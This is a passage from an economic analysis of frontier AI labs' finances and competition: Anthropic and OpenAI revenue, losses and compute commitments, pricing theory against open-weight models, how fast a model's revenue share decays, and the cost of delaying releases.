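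Lower prices have started to affect Anthropic's accounts. The company estimates that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. Anthropic would not necessarily have broken even at the old prices, because customers would have used less. The estimate also doesn't separate price cuts forced by competitors from those made possible by lower serving costs. But it shows that a lab can lose a meaningful amount of revenue to lower prices while its total revenue grows by 47% in a quarter.

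### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. $21.9 billion of the net loss came from a rise in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion under a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the lab's value rises from $100 billion to $250 billion, those shares go from being worth $1 billion to $2.5 billion. The lab records the $1.5 billion increase in its obligation as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone any more money.

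The same thing happened on a larger scale in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. The company lost only $0.7 billion from operations in those six months but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Its investors report corresponding gains. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares.

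Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the first-half loss because the notes are "already de facto converted", meaning that their holders will end up with shares and Anthropic won't have to repay them in cash. This seems right as far as safety spending is concerned. Existing shareholders bear the real cost of the notes by owning a smaller part of the company, so a lab could report an enormous net loss of this kind and still have as much money for safety research as before.

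### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic's promised spending is the more serious financial risk. By the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that falls before 2031, and almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

The commitments before 2031 average roughly $105 billion a year, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of spending. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, more than twice the annualized $80 billion that Sacra estimates for the end of October. This calculation is rough because the total includes equipment that Anthropic may use for years after paying for it.

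Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of September, it had $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following twelve months and $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Customers who pay for what they use, with no fixed subscription, provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these customers can leave at any time.

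Anthropic can also cancel some of its contracts. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a deal that either side can end with 90 days' notice. But Tully found that about 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could fund a much larger safety program today without making a profit. If cheaper models held its revenue down for several years, the fixed payments would take up a growing share of its income, and safety research would be one of the costs it could still cut.

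### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited 2025 results, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference of nearly $40 billion between the two losses mostly to the revaluation of investors' instruments, as at Anthropic.

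Close to half of OpenAI's costs, around $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its investors. This was more than OpenAI received from all its customers, so it relied on investors to cover its remaining costs. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, were also customers and provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around −122%, according to reporting by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion in three months. Anthropic's operating margin that quarter was −35%. Augment warns that the two companies may use different definitions, and OpenAI's numbers are unaudited. The gap is too large for accounting differences to explain fully, but the figures are now two quarters old and both companies have grown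 rapidly since.

### Why estimates of gross margin disagree

Published figures for Anthropic's gross margin in 2026 range from 29% to 85%. Most of the disagreement is over which costs to count.

The low figures come from *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analysis from June (Rolfes, 2026). Rolfes subtracted Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue, $0.71 in the first quarter and a projected $0.56 in the second, from a dollar to get margins of 29% and 44%. The same method applied to the later accounts gives 52% for the second quarter and 42% for the third. But this method counts all computing as a cost of serving customers, including the computing that trains the next model, so it should understate the gross margin.

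The 85% figure comes from Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published just after the October filing. On second-quarter revenue, an 85% margin would put the cost of serving customers at about $1.7 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill. A margin that high is possible only if most of the computing counts as research or some other expense. Rolfes's 44% and Palazzolo's 85% could therefore both be correct.

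Sales through cloud platforms add another complication. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a lab's model through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 serving the customer.

| How the lab treats the cloud company's $20 | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sales expense | $100 | $40 | 60% |
| As a direct cost | $100 | $60 | 40% |
| As money it never received | $80 | $40 | 50% |

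The lab ends up with $40 in every case. Labs also have to decide whether to count serving free chatbot users as a direct cost or as marketing, which could matter a lot for OpenAI.

A lab's gross margin also depends on its mix of customers. Rolfes guesses that heavy users of Anthropic's API might yield margins of 15% to 25%, while subscribers who use the product lightly might yield over 60%. If so, a change in the mix could move a lab's average margin by several points in a quarter, even if its prices and technology stayed the same.

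The margin on serving customers is the more useful number for judging the threat from cheaper models, because a company that hosts open-weight models has to cover serving costs but not most of the training costs. If the 85% figure is right, Anthropic spends $15 to serve a customer who pays $100, and a host with similar costs could charge $20 and still make money. Anthropic could match that price, but it would then have almost nothing left to pay for research. The margin after all computing costs is more useful for judging whether a lab can support itself, because the lab has to keep training new models.

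### Which companies investors thought were threatened

Share prices are some evidence of which companies investors expect cheaper models to hurt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price movements around the releases of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and MiniMax went public in 2026, so the Kimi K3 data includes two Chinese labs whose main business is making models.

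Taboga measured the change in closing price from the first day of each window to the last. The R1 window starts four days after the release, because prices hardly reacted until analyses and adoption figures had circulated.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
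| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI futures | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

The whole market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. R1 came with the claim that DeepSeek had trained a near-frontier model for a small fraction of the usual cost, which Taboga argues investors took as bad news for chip demand. K3 came with no such claim, and running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors seem to have treated K3 as one more competing near-frontier model, which was worst for Zhipu, until then the maker of the highest-scoring open-weight model.

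Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares moved far less than Zhipu's. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, through which they can make money from AI. A cloud company with millions of customers can gain when models get cheaper, much as cloud companies profited from free software such as Linux, while a company that sells little except models has no other business to protect it.

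This is a plausible reading of fairly weak evidence. Event studies normally estimate how much a share price would have moved without the news and subtract that from the actual change, but Taboga reports raw price changes and doesn't claim that the releases caused them. Both windows fell in earnings season, and the July window also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The first window contains only one day of price changes and the second contains two. Zhipu's 35% fall is the most convincing result because it is hard to attribute to general market news. The evidence is weakest for Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither was listed at the time and their prices come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may have been thin.

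Investors' first reaction to R1 was also a poor guide to chip demand. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions soon after releasing K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Both outcomes suggest cheap models don't take profit away from computing suppliers, at least while demand is growing this fast.

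Investors also still expect frontier labs to make large profits. Anthropic sold shares in its November IPO at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Rolfes had calculated in June that even a valuation of $965 billion required a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Almost all of Anthropic's value therefore lies in profits it hasn't earned yet, which depend on customers continuing to pay much more for its models than for the cheaper ones.

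## Why a frontier lab's profit depends on its lead over the next-best model

How much customers will pay for a frontier model depends on what else they could use. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) sets out the basic theory for a single seller whose buyers all like quality but differ in how much they would pay for it. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) adds competitors. The theory implies that even a seller with a very good product earns money only from the gap between that product and the next-best one.

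### Pricing against a free model

Suppose a buyer who pays price p for an AI model of quality s gains θs − p, where θ measures how much the buyer cares about quality. Buyers are spread evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1. A frontier lab sells a model of quality s_H. Anyone can also use an open-weight model of quality s_L at cost, which we assume is zero.

- A buyer picks the frontier model if θs_H − p is more than θs_L, which means θ must be above p/(s_H − s_L).
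- The lab's share of buyers is therefore 1 − p/(s_H − s_L).
- Its profit per potential buyer is p times that share, which is highest at p = (s_H − s_L)/2.
- At that price, half the buyers choose the frontier model and the lab earns (s_H − s_L)/4 per potential buyer.

If s_H is 1 and s_L is 0.5, the lab charges 0.25 and earns 0.125. If the open-weight model improves to 0.8, the lab has to cut its price to 0.10 and earns 0.05. Its profit falls by 60% even though its own model is as good as before and half the buyers still choose it.

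However, each extra unit of s_H still adds 0.25 to profit, so improving the frontier model by 0.1 adds 0.025 regardless of how good the free model is. That is 20% of the lab's profit when the free model is at 0.5 and 50% when it is at 0.8. Cheaper rivals can therefore shrink the money available for safety work without reducing what the lab gains by releasing a better model or loses by waiting.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, assumes that a supplier trains a model only if its margin per unit of use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, at least covers the training cost. In the paper's example, a lab with M potential buyers and a development cost of F needs a lead of at least 4F/M. If development costs 0.08 per potential buyer, the minimum lead is 0.32. The lab makes 0.045 per potential buyer when its lead is 0.5 and loses 0.03 when its lead is 0.2. Once it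 has paid for a model, it will keep selling it in either case, but it wouldn't pay for another if it expected a lead of 0.2. As the expected lead shrinks, the lab's motive to push the frontier stays at full strength until the lead falls below the minimum, then disappears.

A single θ can reasonably describe a buyer, even a company that uses AI for both trivial emails and difficult engineering. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption about how tokens turn into accuracy, one number summarizes a buyer's whole mix of tasks, and in some cases the pricing problem reduces to Mussa and Rosen's.

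### When the cheaper model is also sold for profit

In Shaked and Sutton's theory, companies decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, then set prices. Two companies with identical products would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so they choose different qualities and both make a profit. When the better product improves, both companies earn more because they compete less on price.

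With the same buyers as before, the frontier lab's profit becomes 4s_H²(s_H − s_L)/(4s_H − s_L)² if a profit-seeking company owns the cheaper model. The table also includes a free model that is cheaper to serve than the frontier model.

| Cheaper model | Lab's profit at a lead of 0.5 | Lab's profit at a lead of 0.2 | Gain per extra unit of s_H at a lead of 0.5 | Gain per extra unit of s_H at a lead of 0.2 |
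|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, same serving cost | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Free, serving cost lower by 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Sold for profit | 0.163 | 0.078 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

At a lead of 0.2, the lab earns over 50% more against a profit-seeking rival than against a free model. A narrower lead reduces its profit in all three rows. It also strengthens the lab's motive to improve against a profit-seeking rival and weakens that motive when the frontier model is more expensive to serve, so the motive is constant at 0.25 only in the simplest case.

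A company that makes its money selling a cheaper model also has a reason to stay behind the leader. In this example, its profit is highest when its quality is four-sevenths of the leader's, because if it gets any closer, the price war costs it more than the extra quality brings in. A developer that gives its model away to sell cloud services doesn't have this reason to stay behind. The business plans of open-weight developers therefore matter to frontier labs. If Moonshot manages to collect licence fees from the companies that host Kimi K3, those companies will have to charge more, which would also relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may also stop releasing their models for free. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, note that Meta, which had made its Llama models widely available to download, released Muse Spark in 2026 without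 its weights.

Shaked and Sutton also found that if three companies enter, all of them choose the highest possible quality and none makes a profit. With three leading frontier labs, this would be alarming if buyers cared only about measured quality, but they evidently care about other things too. Using 2025 data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. Buyers of closed models are probably paying partly for reliability, security, support and familiarity. Demirer and colleagues also found that no model led in every use, so several labs can each have a lead with some customers.

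The s in the formulas therefore measures what buyers would pay for, and a benchmark score is only a rough guide to it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that a model's value rises less than proportionally with its quality, but says that someone who expects AI to be transformative might assume the opposite. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from about 13% to 37%. A two-point lead on a test could be worth very little for drafting emails and a great deal for long tasks where every step must be right.

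### Why frontier development gets more expensive

A lab can choose how much to spend on making its models better. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* builds a theory of industrial concentration on this kind of choice. Some fixed costs, such as a basic factory, are required to enter a market. As the market grows, more companies can afford them, and concentration can fall very low. Companies choose other fixed costs, such as research and advertising, to make buyers willing to pay more. The leading companies raise this spending as the market grows, so entry becomes more expensive just when the market looks more attractive to newcomers.

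In the example with a free rival, suppose the cost of developing a model rises with the square of its quality. If the number of buyers doubles, the lab maximizes profit by doubling its model's quality, which quadruples development costs. A bigger market therefore doesn't support many more labs at the frontier. With this cost curve, the lab covers its costs only while the free model is less than half as good as its own. If costs rose with the fifth power of quality, the lab could cover them until the free model was 80% as good. With the steeper curve, the lab stops before the most expensive improvements and so keeps a larger margin on the rest.

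Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of the predictions they tested. Industries that compete through research or advertising had higher minimum concentration, and market growth reduced that minimum more slowly than in other industries. How far this applies depends on whether outspending the leaders wins customers. In a later book, Sutton measured this with a ratio called alpha, which Vahaly, in a review, describes as a new entrant's profitability relative to what existing companies spend on research.

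Spending more seems to buy better AI models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold there over the period studied. Behind the frontier, shared technical progress and developers' own methods sharply cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A lab can therefore buy a lead with enough compute, but it has to keep spending to hold it, because the level it has just reached soon gets much cheaper for everyone else.

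### Whether competition encourages research

More competition doesn't always mean more research. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argue that a company weighs the profit it would make after an innovation against the profit it makes now. When two companies are level, tougher competition cuts what they earn now, which makes getting ahead more attractive. A company that has fallen behind already earns little, and tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it has less reason to innovate.

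Suppose each innovation doubles productivity and there is a small chance of copying the leader for free (a rate of 0.1 in the model). If two companies with equal technology go from full collusion to full competition, each one's research intensity rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The same change lowers the research intensity of a company that is behind from 0.46 to 0.35. Innovation across the industry can therefore follow an inverted U, rising with competition at first and later falling.

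Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, comparing profit margins with patents weighted by citations from later patents. Their fitted curve peaks at an average profit margin of about 5%. To check that competition was driving innovation and not the reverse, they looked at changes in competition caused by privatizations, competition rulings and the EU single market, and found the same shape. They also found it using research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

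Anthropic and OpenAI can't be placed on this curve by profit margin, because their margins are low or negative partly as a result of their research spending. Frontier labs also obviously don't fit the part of Aghion and colleagues' theory in which a company that is one step ahead does no research because its rival automatically learns the previous technology. But the theory's reasoning about level companies fits them well and agrees with the last row of the table above, so competition between near-equal labs probably makes them do more research.

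### Shortages, mixed use and cheaper tiers

In the simple example, hosts can serve any number of customers at cost, so competition keeps the open-weight model's price at zero. Hosts can't serve everyone when computing capacity is scarce. If a shortage let them charge 0.05 for the open-weight model at a quality of 0.8, the frontier lab's profit would rise from 0.05 to 0.078, as long as the lab had enough capacity of its own. But the lab may not keep the extra profit, because its suppliers can also charge more in a shortage, as Anthropic found when it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in one quarter.

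Over a longer period, old chips could hold down the price of cheap models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that an owner of paid-off chips can run models for about a third of what a company buying new chips in 2026 would have to charge. But older chips have less memory, so they suit small and medium models better than very large ones such as Kimi K3.

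The example also assumes each buyer chooses one model, but many companies use several. In that case, θ describes a task, and a company sends its easy tasks to the cheap model and its hard ones to the frontier model. The formula for profit stays the same, but even the most loyal customer sends some work elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular applications each used a different combination of models. Some new models mostly replaced older ones from the same family, while others brought in new use. Demirer and colleagues found that most companies still concentrated their use on one model, and interpreted the use of several as experimentation.

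A company's familiarity with a model helps the lab that made it keep the company as a customer. Xu and colleagues describe how a company that builds on one model learns its weaknesses and how to adjust it, which makes staying cheaper than switching. In their theory, a lab that expects a lot of this learning charges less at first to keep the customer later. The lab's advantage weakens if the company can apply what it has learned to another model.

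Customers' responses to prices give a rough check on this argument. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises short-run use by slightly more than 10%. That is about what the theory implies for a lab with low serving costs, because such a lab would keep raising its price until a further 1% increase lost it about 1% of its sales. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of its own traffic, also finds that even very large price differences don't shift all the demand, and concludes that closed labs keep their pricing power in critical work. However, Demirer and colleagues' estimate covers only the short run, and customers will probably respond more strongly when they have time to test alternatives.

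Frontier labs also sell cheaper models. Mussa and Rosen explain why a single seller might make its cheap product worse than it needs to be. Suppose a lab's best model has a quality of 1 and is worth $100 to a programmer and $20 to an office worker. Its cheap model has a quality of 0.5, is worth half as much to each of them, and sells for $10, the most the office worker will pay. The programmer would come out $40 ahead by buying the cheap model, so the lab can charge at most $60 for the best one. If the lab lowers the cheap model's quality to 0.3 and its price to $6, it can charge $76 for the best one. It then loses $4 on each office worker and gains $16 on each programmer, so its profit rises if there are fewer than four office workers per programmer.

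An open-weight model takes away most of this power. If a free model has a quality of 0.5, the programmer can get $50 of value for free, and the lab can charge no more than $50 for its best model, however bad it makes its cheap one. Alex Smolin, who helped apply Mussa and Rosen's theory to AI, says in TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) that low-value users will move to open models and high-value users will stay. The best response is to cut prices in the middle of the range, where customers are most tempted to leave. Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price of Fable 5, fits that advice.

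### Copying the frontier

In practice, part of an improvement at the frontier spreads to cheaper models, an effect left out of the analysis so far. One way this happens is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This saves the developer much of the trial and error that the first lab paid for.

If 80% of every improvement reached the free model, an extra unit of frontier quality would widen the lead by only 0.2 and raise the lab's profit by 0.05 instead of 0.25. Cheap rivals therefore weaken the motive to push the frontier if they copy the lab's improvements, but not merely by existing. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, too, raising the rate of free copying from 0.1 to 0.5 under full competition cuts the research intensity of companies that are level with each other from 0.90 to 0.62. But copying takes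 time, and the lab can charge the full premium until the copy arrives, which preserves some of the motive.

Price data are consistent with rapid copying but don't prove it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) sorted models by their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and tracked the lowest price in each band. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Possible reasons include distillation and designs that use fewer parameters per token. Mertens's results suggest that followers would catch up to some extent without copying anyone's outputs, because methods improve and spread. A lab can make distillation harder by restricting access to its best model or hiding the model's reasoning, but those measures make the model less useful to paying customers.

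### A lasting premium or unrecovered costs

Matsuoka expects AI to split into a luxury tier and a mass market. In this forecast, the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while reproducing the previous frontier becomes cheaper and costs around $5 million. These figures depend on assumed growth rates, mainly that frontier compute grows 2.5-fold a year and hardware prices fall more slowly. Frontier labs could still make money from customers with difficult, regulated or high-stakes work, and open-weight models would do most of the rest.

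A premium tier of that kind has to grow quickly. If the cost of a run rises 12-fold to 25-fold in four years, the lead multiplied by the size of the market must rise by the same factor, or 86% to 124% a year. If the lead halved in that time, the market would have to grow 24-fold to 50-fold. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than this in the first eight months of 2026, but sustaining that growth for four years is much harder.

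At a margin of 50% after serving costs, a lab would need $36 billion to $76 billion in revenue to pay for one such run, which is large but plausible. Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $80 billion a year in October 2026, although it also has to pay for experiments, staff and failed attempts.

Premium prices also have to hold while cheap models get cheaper. Matsuoka calls premium prices "sticky" if they stay the same in dollars, and "coupled" if customers switching to cheap models makes them fall in proportion to those models' prices. If the memory shortage continues, premium work would have to make up 10–17% of tokens under sticky prices, or 21–38% under coupled prices, to cover the cost of chips bought in 2028 or 2029. Matsuoka considers 10–20% plausible, so the chips would recover their cost only if prices are fairly sticky. Anthropic attributes $600 million in the third quarter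 to price cuts and discounts, which suggests that prices aren't completely sticky.

Grogan (2026) predicts in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that labs won't recover their costs at all. Grogan argues that open-weight models have reached frontier performance, that training on public internet text gives no lasting advantage, and that cloud companies have inflated labs' valuations by investing in their own customers. The main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, when Anthropic's chief executive had projected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion. But that projection was for later, more capable models, so it is little evidence of what o1 cost or what the next advance would cost. Grogan also notes that OpenAI used less initial training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. This shows that labs can allocate their compute differently,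 but it doesn't show that the frontier has become cheap.

Since Grogan wrote in March 2026, the labs' revenue has grown to more than three times its level at the start of the year. That growth makes an imminent collapse look much less likely, but it doesn't prove that the labs will recover their costs. OpenAI was still losing a lot of money in the latest available figures. For Grogan to be right in the long run, cheaper models would have to come close to frontier models in the work that pays best, customers would have to switch, and the cost of staying ahead would have to keep rising anyway. Taboga warns that a lab could lose its margins on models before it has built other services to sell.

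Even then, the frontier labs probably wouldn't all stop at once. Sutton's theory suggests that the weaker ones would drop out first, leaving the survivors with fewer close rivals. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so if frontier development slowed, cheap models would probably improve more slowly too. A lab that could still afford to invest might then rebuild its lead.

For now, customers seem to want better models as well as cheaper ones. In the 2026 journal version of the OpenRouter study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. I therefore think a premium tier is more likely than a general failure to recover costs, but the size of that tier is very uncertain.

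## How quickly a model loses revenue, and what a delayed release costs

Even if customers keep paying a premium for the best models, any one model earns it only briefly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long it lasts. A trained model works as well two years after release as on the first day, so it loses customers only when they find something they prefer.

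### Half the revenue share in twelve weeks

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a weekly record of OpenRouter's traffic, mostly from archived copies of its web pages. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of parameters, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying the tokens it processed by the developer's list prices. To measure capability, they combined many benchmark results from Artificial Analysis into one scale, on which a unit is one standard deviation across all priced models. They call a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability in the week it went on sale.

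The median frontier version loses half its share of the platform's revenue in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96% in a year. These periods are counted from four weeks after launch, because customers are still adopting a new version before then. On average, a frontier version's share shrinks by about 7% a week. GPT-4o's share, for example, peaked at 18% and was below 1% a year after its launch.

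Price cuts on existing models explain almost none of this, because developers of closed models rarely change a version's list price after release. Instead, they seem to let customers gradually leave the old model and offer better value in the next one. The price cuts Anthropic reports fit this pattern, since they were on new versions.

About four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year went to newer versions from other developers. Newer versions from the same developer took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers find it easier to upgrade within one developer's range than to switch.

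The four-fifths figure is less certain than the speed of the decline. A leading model faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so there are hardly any periods without one to use for comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, have constant appeal, and measure other models' gains against them. If those versions must be at least a year old, the rivals' share falls to 53%.

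Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the sharpest decline in the data. It held more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Demand for LLMs* found no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek's or OpenAI's models at the time, which suggests that most of Anthropic's customers upgraded rather than switching to a competitor.

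The speed of the decline depends heavily on what the model is used for. These figures show how fast a frontier version's share of tokens falls within each use.

| Use | Loss of share per week | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 8.1% | 9 weeks |
| Science | 4.7% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 3.7% | 19 weeks |
| Role-play | 2.4% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 1.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | none | – |

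Programming accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the overall average. It is also where customers on Vercel's gateway spend most heavily on Anthropic's models. A coding model can therefore earn a lot of revenue, but only for a short time.

### The decay formula

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard model of demand, in which buyers compare versions on capability and price and a more capable version gets a larger share. When a rival releases something better, every other version's share falls, although nothing about those versions has changed. If prices stay the same and rivals keep pace with the frontier, a version loses share at the rate

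θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, s is the version's own share and g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability.

The paper's estimate of θ is 2.74, so a version one unit more capable than an otherwise identical one gets about 15 times as much use. Frontier capability grew by 1.03 units a year (g), and the average frontier version had a 1.6% share, which left 98.4% to other versions. Multiplying θ by g and by 98.4% gives a loss rate of 2.78 a year. Compounded continuously, that rate leaves a version with e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of its share after a year. Measuring the loss to other products directly, without using θ or g, gives a rate of 2.56, which leaves about 8%.

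The formula also works reasonably well across the twelve kinds of use in the data, with predicted and measured rates nearly matching on average. Buyers are most sensitive to capability in programming, where shares fall fastest, and least sensitive in trivia. But predictions for individual uses can be far off. Programming models lose share 38% faster than predicted, and translation models lose none, although the formula predicts a loss of about 3% a week. The formula therefore explains well why shares fall but only roughly predicts how fast they will fall in a particular market.

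### Shares, dollars and the lab's own position

A model version's revenue can hold steady while its share falls, if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept a twelfth of its original share would have earned as much at the end of that year as at the start. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue had fallen by only 8%.

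The 8% figure probably understates the loss. It leaves out versions that developers withdrew, and OpenRouter's revenue grew much faster than that of the big labs. OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's more than quadrupled. If the market had grown only at those rates, a frontier version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

A model version has little time to repay its development cost. Zhang and colleagues divided the labs' reported revenue among their model versions and found that a typical version's lifetime revenue equals about five months of revenue at its week-four rate. At a 60% margin, a version needs annualized revenue of roughly three times its development cost within about a month of launch to break even.

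Labs survive the rapid loss of revenue from individual models because they build each model using much of what they learned from earlier ones. When a release moves a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead takes about a year to halve, although the data are consistent with anything from six months to four years. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks, even as newer models replaced its older ones. Its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. A lab can hold its position for years if it keeps releasing models, so missing a release could cost it much more than that model's sales.

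### How better open-weight models speed up the loss

The same formula can be used to estimate the pressure from open-weight models. If every closed lab stopped improving and open-weight models improved as fast as the frontier has in the past, each lab would lose share at the rate θ × s₀ × g, where s₀ is the open-weight models' share. With s₀ at 19%, the rate is 0.53 a year, so a lab would lose 41% of its share over a year.

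The capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight version narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 units over the main sample. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a narrowing of this size would raise the alternatives' share from 19% to 39%. The rate of loss would then double to 1.09 a year, and a lab would lose 66% of its share in a year.

These figures are predictions from the formula, and the data so far don't clearly support them. The gap narrowed during the sample period, yet the alternatives' share fell from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards. That share is also a poor measure of open-weight models. It covers free versions, small models and models that couldn't be matched to benchmark data, while paid use of a major open-weight model such as DeepSeek's is counted with the ordinary rivals. Pressure from open-weight developers could therefore be higher than estimated.

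### What a wait of 60 or 90 days would cost

These results allow a rough calculation of what a lab would lose by holding back a finished model for 60 or 90 days, the range in one proposed rule for frontier labs. The calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Zhang and colleagues.

A frontier version loses 7% of its share each week, and rivals cause four fifths of that loss, or 5.6% a week. If a developer delayed a release by 60 days (8.6 weeks) and its rivals didn't delay theirs, the model would launch with e^(−0.056 × 8.6), or 62%, of the share it would otherwise have had. With a 90-day delay, it would launch with 49%.

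| Length of wait | One lab waits: loss of share | One lab waits: loss of revenue over the model's life | All closed labs wait: loss of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 38% | 21–26% | 8% |
| 90 days | 51% | 29–36% | 12% |

The loss of revenue is smaller than the loss of share because the delayed model launches into a bigger market. The ranges assume the market keeps growing as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue did. If it grew as fast as OpenRouter's, the loss of revenue would nearly disappear.

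Most of the cost also disappears if all the closed labs wait, because none of them gains on the others. In the last column, they still lose share to open alternatives at a rate of 0.53 a year. At the higher rate of 1.09, the losses would be 16% and 24%. Paid open-weight models would add to these losses unless their developers waited too.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- An unreleased model loses ground to rivals as fast as one already on sale.
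- The lab doesn't improve the model while it waits. Any extra training would reduce the loss.
- Rivals don't speed up or slow down in response.
- Customers switch as easily as OpenRouter's do, and they probably switch more easily than most. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly, though a lab can switch the users of its own chatbot to a new model overnight.
- The lab's next model still comes out on time.

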